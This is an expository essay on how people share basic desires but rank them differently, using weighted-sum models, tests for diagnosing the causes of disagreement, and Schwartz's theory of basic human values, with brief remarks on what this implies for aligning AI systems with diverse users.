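# Shared Desires, Different Priorities: How Human Values Diverge and What That Means for Consensus and AI Alignment

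## What it means to share desires and differ in priorities

People in most societies want many of the same things, including safety, control over their own lives, the well-being of those close to them and some social standing. They disagree about which matter most when they cannot have them all. One parent keeps a sixteen-year-old at home after dark, and another allows the teenager to go out. Both may care about safety and independence but differ in how much of one they would give up for the other. Anthropologists and psychologists have studied such differences since the middle of the twentieth century. Computer scientists took up the subject later, because an AI system that advises or decides for many people has to act on some ranking of what those people want. *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements* (Hernández-Sánchez, Criado and colleagues, 2026) starts from the observation that members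 of a society probably share a set of values but differ significantly in how they interpret those values and how much importance they give to each.

### The terms

A basic desire is a broad motive that nearly everyone has to some degree, such as safety, freedom or care for others. It becomes a value when a person holds it as a guiding goal across situations, such as at work, at home and when voting. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz (1994), in *Are There Universal Aspects in the Structure and Contents of Human Values?*, defined values as "desirable transsituational goals, varying in importance, that serve as guiding principles". Security and independence meet this definition. Thirst does not, because it is a bodily need that ends with a drink, and neither does a preference for blue ties, because it concerns one kind of object.

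In *Basic Human Values*, Schwartz makes ordering by importance part of the concept of values. A person's values form a system of priorities that characterises that person. A priority is therefore relative. It is how much a value matters to someone compared with their other values, and it can be expressed as a weight where numbers are useful. Two people may feel equally strongly about safety and still give it different priorities, if one of them cares even more about something else.

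A value profile is the full list of one person's weights. The value space is the set of all possible profiles, with one dimension for each value. With three values, the space is a triangle, because the weights must add up to 1 and so only two can vary freely. Each corner stands for someone who cares about only one value, the centre for someone who weights all three equally, and everyone else falls in between. Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues assume that everyone cares at least a little about every value on the list, so their formal definition requires each weight to lie strictly between 0 and 1, which rules out the corners and edges.

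### The weighted model

The simplest way to write all this down is a weighted sum:

U_i(x) = Σ_k w_ik × g_k(x)

Here i is a person, x is an option, and k indexes the goods that people want. The term g_k(x) is the amount of good k that option x delivers, on a scale from 0 to 1. The weight w_ik is the priority that person i gives to good k, and each person's weights sum to 1. The result, U_i(x), is person i's rating of the option. The g terms have no subscript for the person because everyone wants the same goods and accepts the same facts about what each option would deliver. Any difference between two people's ratings of an option must therefore come from their weights.

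Suppose a town ends the year with a surplus and can put it to only one use. It can pay for street lighting and night patrols, which serve safety. It can return the money to residents to use as they please, which serves freedom. Or it can pay for home help for the elderly and the ill, which serves care for others. For simplicity, each policy scores 1 on the desire it serves and 0 on the other two. Three residents have a say. Ana's weights for safety, freedom and care for others are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, in that order. Ben's are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3, and Chloe's are 0.3, 0.1 and 0.6. Ana's rating of the safety policy is then 0.6 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.6, and the other ratings follow in the same way.

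| | Safety policy | Freedom policy | Care policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | **0.6** | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Ben | 0.1 | **0.6** | 0.3 |
| Chloe | 0.3 | 0.1 | **0.6** |

All three people want all three things, but each picks a different policy. Ben would rather have patrols than see the money wasted, since 0.1 is more than zero. Nobody has made a mistake that better information could correct. Majority votes between pairs of policies wouldn't settle the matter either, because each policy loses to one of the other two.

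Real disputes are rarely this simple, but some come close enough for the model to be useful. The encyclopedia article *Values Theory and Research* reports a finding by Kristiansen and Zanna (1994) that supporters of abortion rights emphasise values such as freedom and a comfortable life, while opponents prioritise religious salvation. Each side defends its position by appealing to its own priorities, which does little to persuade people who do not share them. Different weights probably do not fully explain the dispute, since the two sides also disagree about the moral standing of the fetus. The model also applies to conflicts within one person. If someone weights two values nearly equally, an option that serves one rates about as well as an option that serves the other, and the person is torn. The article's example is American liberals, who tend to weight equality and freedom about equally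 and feel ambivalent about affirmative action.

The assumption that everyone accepts the same g terms is a strong one, and an example from Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues shows what happens without it. Four friends have to choose between a private car and car sharing, and they agree to judge by three values: power, tradition and safety. Each friend has their own weights for the values and their own scores, from 1 to 7, for how well each option does on each value. One friend gives the private car 7 on all three values and car sharing 1. Another gives exactly the opposite scores. Their disagreement is entirely about interpretation, and no change of weights could resolve it, because a weighted average of three sevens is always seven.

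A third member of the group scores the private car at 6 for power, because a driver can go anywhere at any time, but only at 3 for safety, because he thinks he drives badly. His weight on safety is 0.6, and the weighted totals are 3.6 for the private car and 4.4 for car sharing. With the weights of the friend who loves private cars (0.4, 0.4 and 0.2), the totals would be 4.2 and 3.8 and he would take the car, so his choice does depend on his priorities. Someone who saw only the four final choices could not tell which friends differed in weights and which in scores.

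The weighted sum also assumes that people can trade any value against any other at some rate. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026), among other works, denies this for some strongly held pairs. People also don't always act on their ratings. Kristiansen and Hotte, quoted in *Values Theory and Research*, observed in 1996 that values, attitudes and behaviour are related but that the relations are often small. The model is therefore a poor forecast of what people will do on a given occasion, and is best read as an account of what they would favour on reflection.

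### When different weights become a conflict

Ana, Ben and Chloe could weigh the goods differently and never quarrel. The difference leads to conflict only if the goods compete for limited resources and one choice binds everyone.

Competition between goods follows from the formula. Take any two options, x and y, and subtract one rating from the other:

U_i(x) − U_i(y) = Σ_k w_ik × [g_k(x) − g_k(y)]

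If x is at least as good as y on every good, none of the terms in brackets is negative, so no set of weights can make anyone prefer y. People can split over x and y only if each is better than the other on at least one good. If the town's surplus were three times as large, it could fund the patrols, the refund and the home help together. Each resident would rate the package at 1, and the dispute would end with everyone's weights unchanged.

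But more money does not always help, because what is scarce may be time, attention or room for incompatible ways of living. Schwartz points out that seeking success is likely to get in the way of helping others who need one's help, and that pursuing novelty tends to undermine time-honoured customs. A richer town would still have to decide whether to keep the old market in its main square or replace it with something new.

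The subtraction also shows that each weight multiplies a gap, so a large weight on a small gap may count for less than a small weight on a large one. Decision analysts account for this with swing weighting. The UK government's guidance, *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases*, treats it as critical to consider both the relative importance of each criterion and the difference between the best and worst options on it. Suppose the town compares two plans for its streets. Plan P scores 0.9 on safety, 0.2 on freedom and 0.5 on care, and Plan Q scores 0.8, 0.7 and 0.5. Ana puts safety first, but she rates Q at 0.74 and P at 0.65 because P's lead on safety is slight and Q's lead on freedom is wide. Ben, who puts freedom first, also prefers Q, by 0.65 to 0.36, as does Chloe, who puts care first, by 0.61 to 0.59.

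*Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026), a study of how to align AI systems with different cultures, describes cases in which people gave much the same answer to a question but ranked the values behind it differently. For example, among answers that neighbours should leave a matter to personal choice, one ranking put educating people with facts and figures first, and another put respecting people's freedom to choose their lives first. A shared answer is therefore weak evidence of shared priorities, and a survey of priorities can make a population look more divided than it is over actual decisions.

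If Ana, Ben and Chloe could each spend a third of the surplus as they liked, no single choice would have to bind them all. Ana might fit better locks, Ben might take a trip he has long wanted to make, and Chloe might pay for a neighbour's nurse. Their priorities would differ as much as before, but each could follow their own without having to outvote the others. Milton Friedman built a case for markets on this point in *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962). In the passage that Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2012) reproduces, he argues that political decisions tend to enforce conformity, whereas in a market each man can "vote" for the colour of tie he wants and get it, whatever the majority prefers.

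Ties make the argument look easier than it is. Schwartz does not count a taste in ties as a value, and a stranger's tie makes hardly anyone's life worse. Street lighting is different because Ana cannot buy a lit street for herself alone. If Ben spends his share on a fast motorcycle, Ana is less safe, even though no one has voted on anything.

A deeper difficulty is that some values are about how other people live. In the European Social Survey of 2002–3, interviewers asked more than 35,000 people whether gay men and lesbians should be free to live their own life as they wish. According to Schwartz, respondents who gave more importance to tradition and conformity were less likely to agree, and those who gave more importance to hedonism or to universalism (his term for concern with the welfare of all people and of nature) were more likely to agree. The statement is a proposal to let people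 live by their own ranking of values, and support for it depended on how respondents ranked theirs. A policy of "live and let live" removes many conflicts, but people with some value profiles will regard it as a defeat.

How much conflict a set of profiles produces therefore depends a good deal on which choices must be the same for everyone. An AI system that behaves the same way for all its users puts them in the position of the town with one surplus to spend. A system that adapts to each user is closer to the tie shop, at least until what it does for one user affects another.

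### How the idea became measurable

The idea that people share concerns but rank them differently is old. It took a testable form in 1961, when Florence Kluckhohn and Fred Strodtbeck published *Variations in Value Orientations*. They proposed that every society has to answer the same few questions: how people should relate to time, to nature and to one another, what should move them to act, and what human nature is like. They also proposed that each question has only a few possible answers, which people everywhere know, and that cultures differ in the order in which they prefer them. For instance, a society may look first to the past, the present or the future, but its members will recognise all three outlooks. Kluckhohn and Strodtbeck developed measures of these preferences and used them to describe five cultural groups in the southwestern United States. They ranked the answers to each question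 separately, so their results cannot show whether a group cares more about its relation to nature than about its relation to time.

The social psychologist Milton Rokeach applied the idea to individuals and their values, claiming in *The Nature of Human Values* (1973) that people hold the same values to different degrees. He listed 36 values and had people rank them by importance. *Values Theory and Research* recounts that in a national sample of Americans, both men and women ranked a world at peace, family security and freedom high. They differed on a comfortable life, which only men strongly valued, and salvation, which only women did.

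Findings like these fit the claim but don't quite prove it, because respondents who must rank every item cannot reject any. Rokeach chose his 36 values to be reasonably comprehensive and universally applicable, but he wrote that nobody could yet claim that they were. Schwartz later let respondents mark a value as opposed to their own values, because people in one culture may reject a goal that people in another find desirable. Universal sharing is best treated as a good first approximation, with exceptions to look for.

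### The order of work

When people disagree about values, it helps to take the questions in a certain order, since an early error spoils the later steps. The first step is to find the cause. The friends who score the private car in opposite ways, for example, would gain nothing from negotiating over weights. If priorities are the cause, the next step is to list the values at stake and measure how much each counts for each person. Those measurements then need to be checked, because the formula adds safety to freedom as though both came in the same unit, and some people refuse to trade one for the other. Comparing profiles to judge how far apart two people or nations are means much only after that check. The search for agreement comes last because its prospects depend on those distances, on whether some option can serve several goods at once, and on how many of the choices have to be the same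 for everyone.

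## Finding the cause of a disagreement

Two people who disagree about a policy may want the same things and rank them in the same order. They may disagree because one of them has heard something false, because they call different acts fair, because they differ on whose welfare matters, or because they both want the same house.

A longer version of the weighted sum shows where each cause of disagreement comes in:

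U_i(x) = Σ_j c_ij × Σ_k w_ik × m_ik(o_ij(x))

o_ij(x) is what person i expects option x to do to person j. The function m_ik scores that outcome from 0 to 1 on value k, based on what i thinks the value requires. The weight w_ik is i's priority for the value, as before, and c_ij is how much person j counts to i. Factual disputes are differences in o, disputes about what a value requires are differences in m, and disputes about who counts are differences in c. Rivalry is also a difference in c, since each rival puts himself first. If people agree on o, m and c, the formula reduces to the simple weighted sum, and they can disagree only because their weights differ.

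Each test changes one term and holds the others fixed. The tests start with facts, because evidence can settle them, and end with priorities, because a difference in any other term can look like a difference in priorities.

### Beliefs about the facts

To test whether a disagreement is factual, both sides can say what they would favour if the disputed claim were true, and then what they would favour if it were false. Scott Alexander gives the example of foreign aid in *Fundamental Value Differences Are Not That Fundamental* (2018), an essay on his blog Slate Star Codex. One person believes that aid helps poor countries, and another believes that it props up corrupt governments. If both would pay for aid that worked and neither would pay for aid that didn't, they disagree about facts rather than values and can look at the evidence.

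Pollsters sometimes run this test by accident. The blog post *Are There Even Any Value Differences At All?*, on Mistakes Were Made, compares two polls of Republicans about an American strike on Iran. In YouGov's poll, 23% were in favour. In CNN's, only 27% were opposed, but the question was conditional on a fact, which the post takes to be whether Iran was pursuing a nuclear weapon. The gap is probably smaller than it looks, because YouGov's figure is for supporters, CNN's is for opponents, and many people may have been undecided. Still, it suggests that much of the disagreement was about what Iran was doing.

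The test fails when people do not accept the supposition. According to the same post, 47% of respondents opposed bombing Iran whatever the facts. The post suggests that some may have remembered the claims about Saddam Hussein's weapons and dismissed any such premise as propaganda. If so, they were not answering the question they were asked. If someone opposes aid because of corruption, but cites taxes instead once corruption is ruled out, and then something else, their belief about corruption was probably not the reason for their opposition.

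### What a value requires

In psychology, a value instantiation is a concrete act or situation that a person thinks an abstract value calls for. Two people can both value loyalty while one thinks of keeping a friend's secret and the other thinks of telling the friend an unwelcome truth. To test whether this kind of difference is causing a disagreement, each side can list the acts it has in mind without using the value word, then exchange lists. If each recognises the other's acts as examples of the value and the disagreement fades, they had been thinking of different examples of the same value.

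Hanel, Maio and colleagues (2018) ran something close to this test across countries in *Cross-Cultural Differences and Similarities in Human Value Instantiation*. In their first study, 630 people, mostly students, in north-east Brazil, south-west India and south Wales each received four of 23 values and described typical situations in which each value mattered, including who was there and what those people did. Even within a country, people shared few examples. At least half of the respondents gave the same example for a value in only seven cases in Brazil, seven in Britain and none in India. Large differences between countries were even rarer. In one, 62% of the Brazilians but only 3% of the Indians mentioned putting rubbish in a bin as an example of protecting the environment. In another, 57% of the British but only 6% of the Indians mentioned art as an example of creativity.

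The second study asked 677 students in Brazil and Britain to match examples to values, choosing from six values each time. The Brazilians as a group matched 94 of 138 examples to the intended value, and the British matched 110 of 137. Each group also did fairly well on examples typical only of the other country. The Brazilians matched 34 of the 46 British examples, and the British matched 37 of the 56 Brazilian ones. Only five examples divided the two groups sharply. One was living your own life and not following the crowd, which 83% of the British matched to freedom and 84% of the Brazilians matched to self-discipline.

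People think of different examples of a value, but they mostly recognise the ones they did not think of. This fits with *Mapping the Structure of Human Values through Conceptual Representations* (Coelho, Hanel and colleagues, 2018), in which 1,086 people in Britain and Brazil judged which values are close in meaning. Their judgements broadly matched the arrangement that Schwartz had derived from people's motives. Disagreements of this kind should therefore be fairly easy to clear up if people name the act they have in mind. People from the same country need to do this as much as people from different countries, because the answers varied more within countries than between them. The evidence is limited because the samples were mostly students, only about 35 people per country answered for each value, and many of the Indian answers, written in a second language, were hard to interpret. Multiple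 choice also makes recognition easier than it would be in an argument.

What people take an act to mean can reverse the effect of a value. In *Social Construction of the Value–Behavior Relation*, Ponizovskiy, Grigoryan and colleagues (2019) showed 1,724 online participants short descriptions of a choice, one of which was whether to hire an immigrant for an IT job. Among participants who read that the applicant had suffered discrimination, willingness to hire him was 0.52 points higher on a seven-point scale for each additional point of concern for equality and justice. Among those who read that a former employee had accused him of sexual harassment, it was 0.39 points lower. However, the accusation is also a new fact about the applicant, so the experiment does not separate the effect of beliefs about the world from that of ideas about what justice requires. The facts test is therefore worth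 repeating whenever an exchange of lists turns up a new claim.

The example people think of also affects how strongly they act on a value. *Applying the value of equality unequally*, by Maio, Hahn and colleagues, found across four experiments that people shared points between groups more equally after thinking about a typical case of equality than after thinking about an unusual one.

Exchanging lists misleads anyone who confuses recognizing that an act serves a value with supporting the act. Hanel and colleagues cite earlier findings that people in Turkey value equality as much as people in other European countries do but endorse gender equality less. Some Turks may not see relations between men and women as a matter of equality, while others may see them that way but give more weight to tradition. If a person agrees that an act serves the value and still opposes it, the disagreement comes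 from something other than how they interpret the value.

### Who counts

Sometimes people agree about facts and values but disagree about whose welfare should count. We can test for this by changing the beneficiaries of a proposal from foreigners to compatriots while keeping its cost and effects the same. If someone's answer changes, they count the two groups differently.

Alexander thinks people are too quick to see fundamental differences in values, and he treats concern for foreigners as a hard case for this view. Some isolationists say on principle that their country should not spend money abroad, while some cosmopolitans say that foreigners count exactly as much as fellow citizens. Alexander replies that almost nobody acts on either principle. He has never heard cosmopolitans seriously propose moving most of the budget of Medicaid, the American health programme for the poor, to clinics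 in Africa, where a dollar goes much further. He also did not hear nativists object when the United States sent help to Japan after the 2011 tsunami. He concludes that people's views lie along a bell curve and that nearly everyone feels some pull both ways. He thinks people come up with the principles afterwards, to tidy up a muddle of opinions.

This is a good argument against the picture of two camps with nothing in common, but it leaves a difference of degree. Alexander accepts this, since the aid budget still has to be some specific number. In the formula, he has replaced a c of zero for foreigners with a small positive value. Suppose a nativist counts a foreigner one-fiftieth as much as a neighbour. He will favour sending a rescue team abroad whenever it does more than fifty times as much good there as at home, and he will be consistent in doing so. The help for Japan is therefore weaker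 evidence of muddled thinking than Alexander takes it to be.

Alexander also points to how fast opinions on immigration change. He says half the liberals who now find opposition to immigration incomprehensible opposed it themselves ten years earlier. Views that change so quickly look more like political convenience than deep values. But the survey question behind this claim was about immigrants' hard work and talents, which he admits is a factual matter, and a party's average can also shift because different people have joined it. In a follow-up, *Value Differences As Differently Crystallized Metaphysical Heuristics* (2018), he takes up his readers' idea that people need answers to hard philosophical questions to decide how to act, and that what look like different values may be rules of thumb that became fixed in different ways.

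Changing the beneficiaries often changes other things too, and then the test measures the wrong thing. A reader commenting on Mistakes Were Made observed that Americans see Japan as an ally, hard-working and less corrupt than most African countries. Someone who would help Japan but not Chad may therefore be responding to beliefs about where the money would go. Describing both groups in the same terms, including the share of the money that reaches them, avoids this problem.

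### Rivalry for the same good

People can also come into conflict because they want the same thing. In *Leviathan* (1651), Hobbes observes that two men become enemies if they desire the same thing and cannot both have it, even if they share the same character and principles. Kant makes the same point in *The Critique of Practical Reason* (1788) with a joke in which Francis I of France pledges to want whatever the Emperor Charles V wants, when both want Milan. Kant was arguing that the universal desire for happiness cannot supply a law for everyone, because each person wants his own happiness and those wishes agree only by accident.

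Imagining that the parties trade places helps distinguish rivalry from a difference in priorities. If Francis had been emperor and Charles king of France, each would still have wanted Milan for himself, and the quarrel would have continued with their roles reversed. If Ana's vote for patrols reflects her priorities, she would still vote for them after moving into Ben's house and taking over his job. If she wouldn't, perhaps because Ben's street is already safe, then her vote reflected her situation more than her priorities. Doubling the supply doesn't distinguish the two cases, because it could end both disputes. A second Milan would have satisfied both rulers, but a larger surplus would also have ended the dispute between Ana, Ben and Chloe, which was about priorities.

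Hobbes's other two causes of quarrel show how these tests can fail. One is distrust, which he calls diffidence. People who would be content with what they have may attack first because they expect to be attacked. Their apparent rivalry rests on a belief about other people's intentions, so reassurance may help more than a larger supply. The other is glory, which makes men fight over "a word, a smile, a different opinion". A second Milan would not satisfy a ruler who wanted to be the only one with Milan. If a quarrel continues after the shortage ends, the parties were probably competing for rank.

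### What is left over

Priorities need their own test, because the disagreement that remains at this stage may come partly from mistakes in earlier steps. The test is to keep the facts, the acts and the people fixed and vary only the amounts of freedom and safety. Ana and Ben can each be asked how much more freedom a policy would have to offer before they would accept a given loss of safety. If both would eventually accept the loss but at different points, they give freedom and safety different weights. Ana and Ben have to answer for themselves, because people often exaggerate how far the other side's views are from their own.

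Two results would count against the diagnosis. If Ana's switching point moves when the same trade is worded differently, that suggests she is reacting to the wording. If no amount of freedom is enough for her, she may be refusing to trade at all, which a weight can't describe.

### Whether any disagreement is fundamental

A moral disagreement is fundamental if it would survive full agreement on the facts and on what each act means. If these tests always found a cause other than priorities or who counts, no moral disagreement would be fundamental. Philosophers have argued for centuries about whether any are. In Hume's *A Dialogue* (1751), a traveller called Palamedes tells the narrator about a country, Fourli, whose morals seem the exact opposite of the narrator's. Fourli turns out to be ancient Athens, with a few details from Rome, as Pomona College's course guide explains. The narrator replies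 that Athenians and modern Europeans approve of the same traits, those that are useful or agreeable to their owner or to others. An Athenian who left a newborn to die would have said he did it out of love, because he thought poverty worse than death. The narrator compares the two peoples to the Rhine and the Rhône, which both obey gravity but flow in opposite directions because the ground slopes differently.

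Hume did allow for different priorities. His narrator concedes that custom may lead one people to favour useful qualities and another to favour agreeable ones. He has more trouble with the philosopher Diogenes and with Pascal, who prized neither kind, and he sets them aside as men who led "artificial" lives. This is a weak point, because someone could defend any theory by calling its counterexamples artificial.

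Two twentieth-century psychologists sharpened the argument. Karl Duncker, in *Ethical Relativity?* (1939), held that people judge an act by its meaning in a particular situation, so two societies may judge the same outward act differently without differing in values. For example, medieval Christians condemned interest on loans when most borrowers were poor and needed the money to live. In a commercial economy, borrowers invest the money, and interest gives the lender a share of the profit. Solomon Asch, in *Social Psychology* (1952), discussed societies in which children kill their parents before the parents grow frail. If people there believe that the dead forever keep the body they died with, killing a healthy parent is an act of care. In both examples, checking for differences in facts or instantiation would reveal the cause of the disagreement before anyone had to consider priorities.

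The philosopher Richard Brandt looked for a moral disagreement that differing factual beliefs could not explain. In *Hopi Ethics* (1954), based on fieldwork among the Hopi of Arizona, he described how children caught birds and played with them so roughly that the birds soon died, and adults did not object. He tried to find a belief that would explain this, such as that birds feel no pain, but found none. He concluded that the Hopi and their critics probably differed in a basic attitude to animal suffering, which would make this a disagreement about whose interests count.

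Michele Moody-Adams replied in *Fieldwork in Familiar Places* (1997) that Brandt could not establish that the Hopi and outsiders understood the act in the same way, as his conclusion required. A visitor can miss a belief that people hold, and a few informants cannot speak for a whole people. Her objection is fair, but the same limits of fieldwork also make it hard to show that a hidden difference in belief explains the disagreement.

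Disagreements between people who know each other well avoid part of this difficulty. Alexander describes one with a former girlfriend who shared nearly all his political and philosophical views. She thought creating additional happy people was good in itself, and he did not. They debated it perhaps a dozen times and came no closer to agreeing. We have only his recollection, but the two spoke the same language and had much the same picture of the world, unlike Brandt and the Hopi.

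Much of the interest in such cases comes from the argument from disagreement against moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. J. L. Mackie gave the best-known version in *Ethics* (1977), where he argued that people's ways of life explain the variety of moral codes better than the idea that everyone perceives objective values but most people perceive them badly. Scientists disagree too, but hardly anyone infers from this that there are no facts about nature. The argument therefore depends on there being moral disagreements that would survive better information and clearer thinking.

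A difference in weights alone gives limited support to moral anti-realism, because people can care about things to different degrees without contradicting each other. Ana cares more about safety than Ben does, and both can describe their concerns truthfully. They contradict each other only if Ana adds that the town ought to put safety first and Ben denies it. If well-informed and careful people kept disagreeing about that, it would be evidence against a single correct ranking that anyone can discover through enough thought. Realism could still be true, since one of them may be mistaken, or the moral facts may exclude some rankings and permit several others. A shared list of desires doesn't prove realism either, because members of one species with similar needs would share much of the list anyway.

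*Mistakes Were Made* takes a quicker route, suggesting that if realism is true, a difference in values is just a factual disagreement about which things are good. But calling the difference factual doesn't resolve the conflict. Ben could concede that safety should come first and still want his refund.

### A dispute taken through the tests

Suppose the government asks the town to let 200 asylum seekers live in an empty school. Ben supports the plan and Ana opposes it. Her weights are still 0.6 for safety, 0.3 for freedom and 0.1 for care, and his are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3. The table gives Ana's scores for the plan as she and Ben go through the tests. The scores are invented, and they already include her view of who counts.

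| Ana's view | Safety | Freedom | Care | Her rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open the school, at the start | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| After agreeing on the facts about crime | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.48 |
| After agreeing on what safety covers | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.54 |
| If the guests were flood victims from the next county | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| If the town also hired a second doctor | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.63 |
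| Leave the school shut | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.66 |

Ana expected crime to rise, but after she and Ben look at what happened in similar towns, she raises her safety score for the plan from 0.20 to 0.50. When they compare what they mean by safety, she finds that she had included street noise, and she agrees that noise is a nuisance, not a danger. Ben then asks how she would feel about taking in flood victims from the next county. Her score for care rises from 0.30 to 0.90, so she does count foreigners for less, although the higher score adds only 0.06 to her rating because she gives care a low weight. Finally, the town's only doctor is fully booked, and Ana and the newcomers would compete for appointments. She says she would want an appointment just as much in their place, which shows that this part of the disagreement is rivalry, and a second doctor would remove it.

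Even then she would leave the school shut, by 0.66 to 0.63. With his own weights and the scores in the second-last row, Ben would open it, by 0.635 to 0.47, so this last part of the disagreement is about priorities. Ana can check this by changing the scores. If wardens at the school gate would raise her safety score to 0.75, the plan would rate 0.69 and she should say yes. If she still said no, something other than her weights would be affecting her decision.

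The guests in the actual plan are not flood victims. Without a second doctor, Ana's rating stays at 0.54, and the remaining gap of 0.12 combines her view of who counts, the competition for appointments and her priorities. Her weights alone did not cause the disagreement, since Ben's weights applied to her original scores would also have kept the school shut, by 0.47 to 0.41. But the weights do affect how much each mistake matters. Ana's belief about crime lowered her rating of the plan by 0.18. With Ben's weights it would have lowered it by only 0.03, so he may well wonder why she keeps coming back to the crime figures.

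## Listing shared desires and measuring priorities

The example gave Ana, Ben and Chloe three goods to weigh, but a researcher measuring real priorities must first decide which goods to list. If someone votes out of religious duty and the questionnaire covers only safety, freedom and care for others, the researcher will wrongly attribute the vote to one of those three.

### Ten values from three requirements

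Schwartz derived his list from three requirements that every person and society must meet: the biological needs of individuals, the coordination of people who deal with one another, and the survival and smooth running of groups. People turn these requirements into goals and name those goals so they can discuss them. Conformity, for example, reflects the need to hold back impulses that would hurt others or disrupt the group. Universalism develops only when people meet outsiders, see that groups depend on one another, and notice that natural resources are scarce.

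The table lists the ten values. The last column gives the nineteen narrower values that *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values* (Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues, 2012) later divided them into.

| Value | Goal | Requirements behind it | Narrower values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | Independent thought and action | Individual, coordination | Thought; action |
| Stimulation | Excitement, novelty and challenge | Individual | Stimulation |
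| Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself | Individual | Hedonism |
| Achievement | Success by social standards | Coordination, group | Achievement |
| Power | Status, and control of people and resources | Coordination, group | Dominance; resources; face (public image) |
| Security | Safety and stability of self and society | All three | Personal; societal |
| Conformity | Restraint of acts that upset others or break norms | Coordination, group | Rules; interpersonal |
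| Tradition | Respect for custom and religion | Group | Tradition; humility |
| Benevolence | Welfare of people close to oneself | All three | Caring; dependability |
| Universalism | Welfare of all people and of nature | Individual, group | Concern; nature; tolerance |

Rokeach chose his 36 values without such a theory. Schwartz (2023), in *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations*, a chapter from the planning of the European Social Survey, criticises him for leaving out power and tradition. But the three requirements do not determine the number of values. Schwartz and Bilsky (1987), in *Toward A Universal Psychological Structure of Human Values*, started from the same requirements and arrived at eight values.

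### The circle and how to test it

Schwartz arranged the values in a circle, in the order of the table, with universalism next to self-direction. Conformity and tradition share one segment, with tradition on the outside. Neighbouring values share a motive. Power and achievement, for instance, both involve a wish for esteem, and power and security both involve controlling people and resources to ward off threats. A single act can therefore serve two neighbouring values, but it tends to hinder the values opposite the ones it serves.

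In the circle, openness to change (self-direction and stimulation) lies opposite conservation (security, conformity and tradition), and self-enhancement (power and achievement) lies opposite self-transcendence (benevolence and universalism). Hedonism belongs partly to openness to change and partly to self-enhancement.

Schwartz tested the circle with multidimensional scaling, which turns a table of correlations into a map. Respondents rated 56 specific values, such as creativity, wealth and social order. For each pair of values, he calculated how closely the ratings rose and fell together across respondents. Without using the theory, a computer program then plotted each value as a point on a flat map, placing values closer together the more strongly their ratings correlated. Schwartz drew boundaries on the map to mark a region for each broad value in his theory. He counted a region as confirmed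 if he had assigned at least 70% of the points in it to that broad value beforehand.

By 1994 Schwartz had mapped values in 97 samples from 44 countries, mostly of schoolteachers and university students. The opposition between openness and conservation appeared in 96 of them, and the one between self-enhancement and self-transcendence appeared in 94. All ten values had separate regions in only 29% of the samples, although values that shared a region were usually next to each other in the predicted order. Ten samples matched that order perfectly, and all but one of the 97 came closer to it than expected by chance.

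Drawing boundaries after seeing the points leaves some room for judgement. A stricter method rotates each sample's map onto the average map and calculates how well they agree, where 1 is a perfect match and anything below 0.85 is a mismatch. When Ronald Fischer applied it in 2013 to 53 samples of teachers who had answered Schwartz's original questionnaire, the average agreement was only 0.525. A newer questionnaire has since reached 0.953. The two broad oppositions have had good support from the start, but the evidence for the exact order depends heavily on the questionnaire.

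Values that sit opposite each other on the map conflict for most people, but not for everyone. People who rate tradition high relative to their other values tend to rate stimulation relatively low, though some rate both high. People who rate one value high also tend to rate its neighbours high, so the ten values capture fewer than ten independent ways in which people can differ.

### The search for missing motives

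Schwartz and his collaborators checked whether the list was complete by inviting additions. *Value Hierarchies across Cultures* (Schwartz and Bardi, 2001) reports that researchers in 18 countries each added up to six values that mattered in their culture and seemed to be missing. The team decided in advance which of the ten values each addition expressed, then checked whether people's ratings of it correlated with their ratings of the standard items for that value. The ratings did correlate, and the team found no new motive.

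An earlier round of additions produced one partial exception. Among Polish teachers, four values about good citizenship formed a separate region between security and conformity, but among Polish students they fell inside security. Schwartz also tested an eleventh value, spirituality, and rejected it because it formed a region in only 42% of samples, even after he relaxed the criterion.

This is good evidence that the list has no large gap, though Schwartz does not call it proof. The suggested additions came from academics who had just read a list of 56 values, and the team counted a new motive as covered if it correlated with an old one. In 1994 Schwartz saw no substantial empty areas on the map of values, but two of the values added in 2012, face and humility, filled large gaps between the broad groups. Health may be another omission. The original questionnaire treated it as part of security,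 but in 45% of 255 samples it appeared elsewhere on the map.

### How finely to divide the circle

Schwartz compares the circle of values to the circle of colours, where red shades into orange and people draw boundaries for convenience. In 1992 he called his division of the circle into ten values "arbitrary" and expected a better one to replace it.

Dividing a value into finer parts is useful when people agree about the value as a whole but disagree about its parts. Schwartz and colleagues cite a study of Italy, Spain and Germany in which people who cared about societal security were more likely to think that immigration does harm, while caring about personal security made no difference. In the dispute over the empty school, Ana's single weight for safety would not show which kind of safety she had in mind. Researchers can also recover finer values from old surveys, and *Applying the Refined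 Values Theory to Past Data* is one attempt.

 That 2013 paper found several of the narrower values in answers that 7,352 people in 13 countries had given to a 40-question survey.

*Measuring the Refined Theory of Individual Values in 49 Cultural Groups* (Schwartz and Cieciuch, 2021) is the largest test of the nineteen values, covering 53,472 people and 32 language versions of a questionnaire with three questions per value. On a map combining all the groups, the nineteen values fell in the predicted order. The separate maps for 40 of the 49 groups matched the combined one on both of its dimensions, and only Ecuador, Ghana and the Philippines clearly failed to match on one. Answers to the three questions were acceptably consistent in at least 41 groups for fifteen of the values, but in only four groups for humility.

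People in many groups also did not clearly separate achievement, dominance and wealth. The separation was weaker in less developed countries, and Schwartz and Cieciuch suggest that where life is precarious, self-interest of any kind matters more and the distinctions between kinds matter less. So the right number of values may differ between societies. Most samples were convenience samples, and many consisted of people in their early twenties, so they do not represent whole nations.

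The number of values a survey can distinguish also depends on how many questions it has time to ask. The European Social Survey asks 21, and the answers distinguish only seven of the ten values. At the coarsest, a researcher can divide the circle of values into two parts.

Splitting a value into parts can change how much it counts. If someone cares equally about everything on a list of ten values, universalism and hedonism each get a weight of 1/10. On the list of nineteen, which splits universalism into three parts, universalism gets 3/19 and hedonism gets 1/19. Universalism now counts three times as much as hedonism, even though the person hasn't changed. Anyone who turns a list into weights should therefore assign weights to the broad values first and then divide each weight among the parts.

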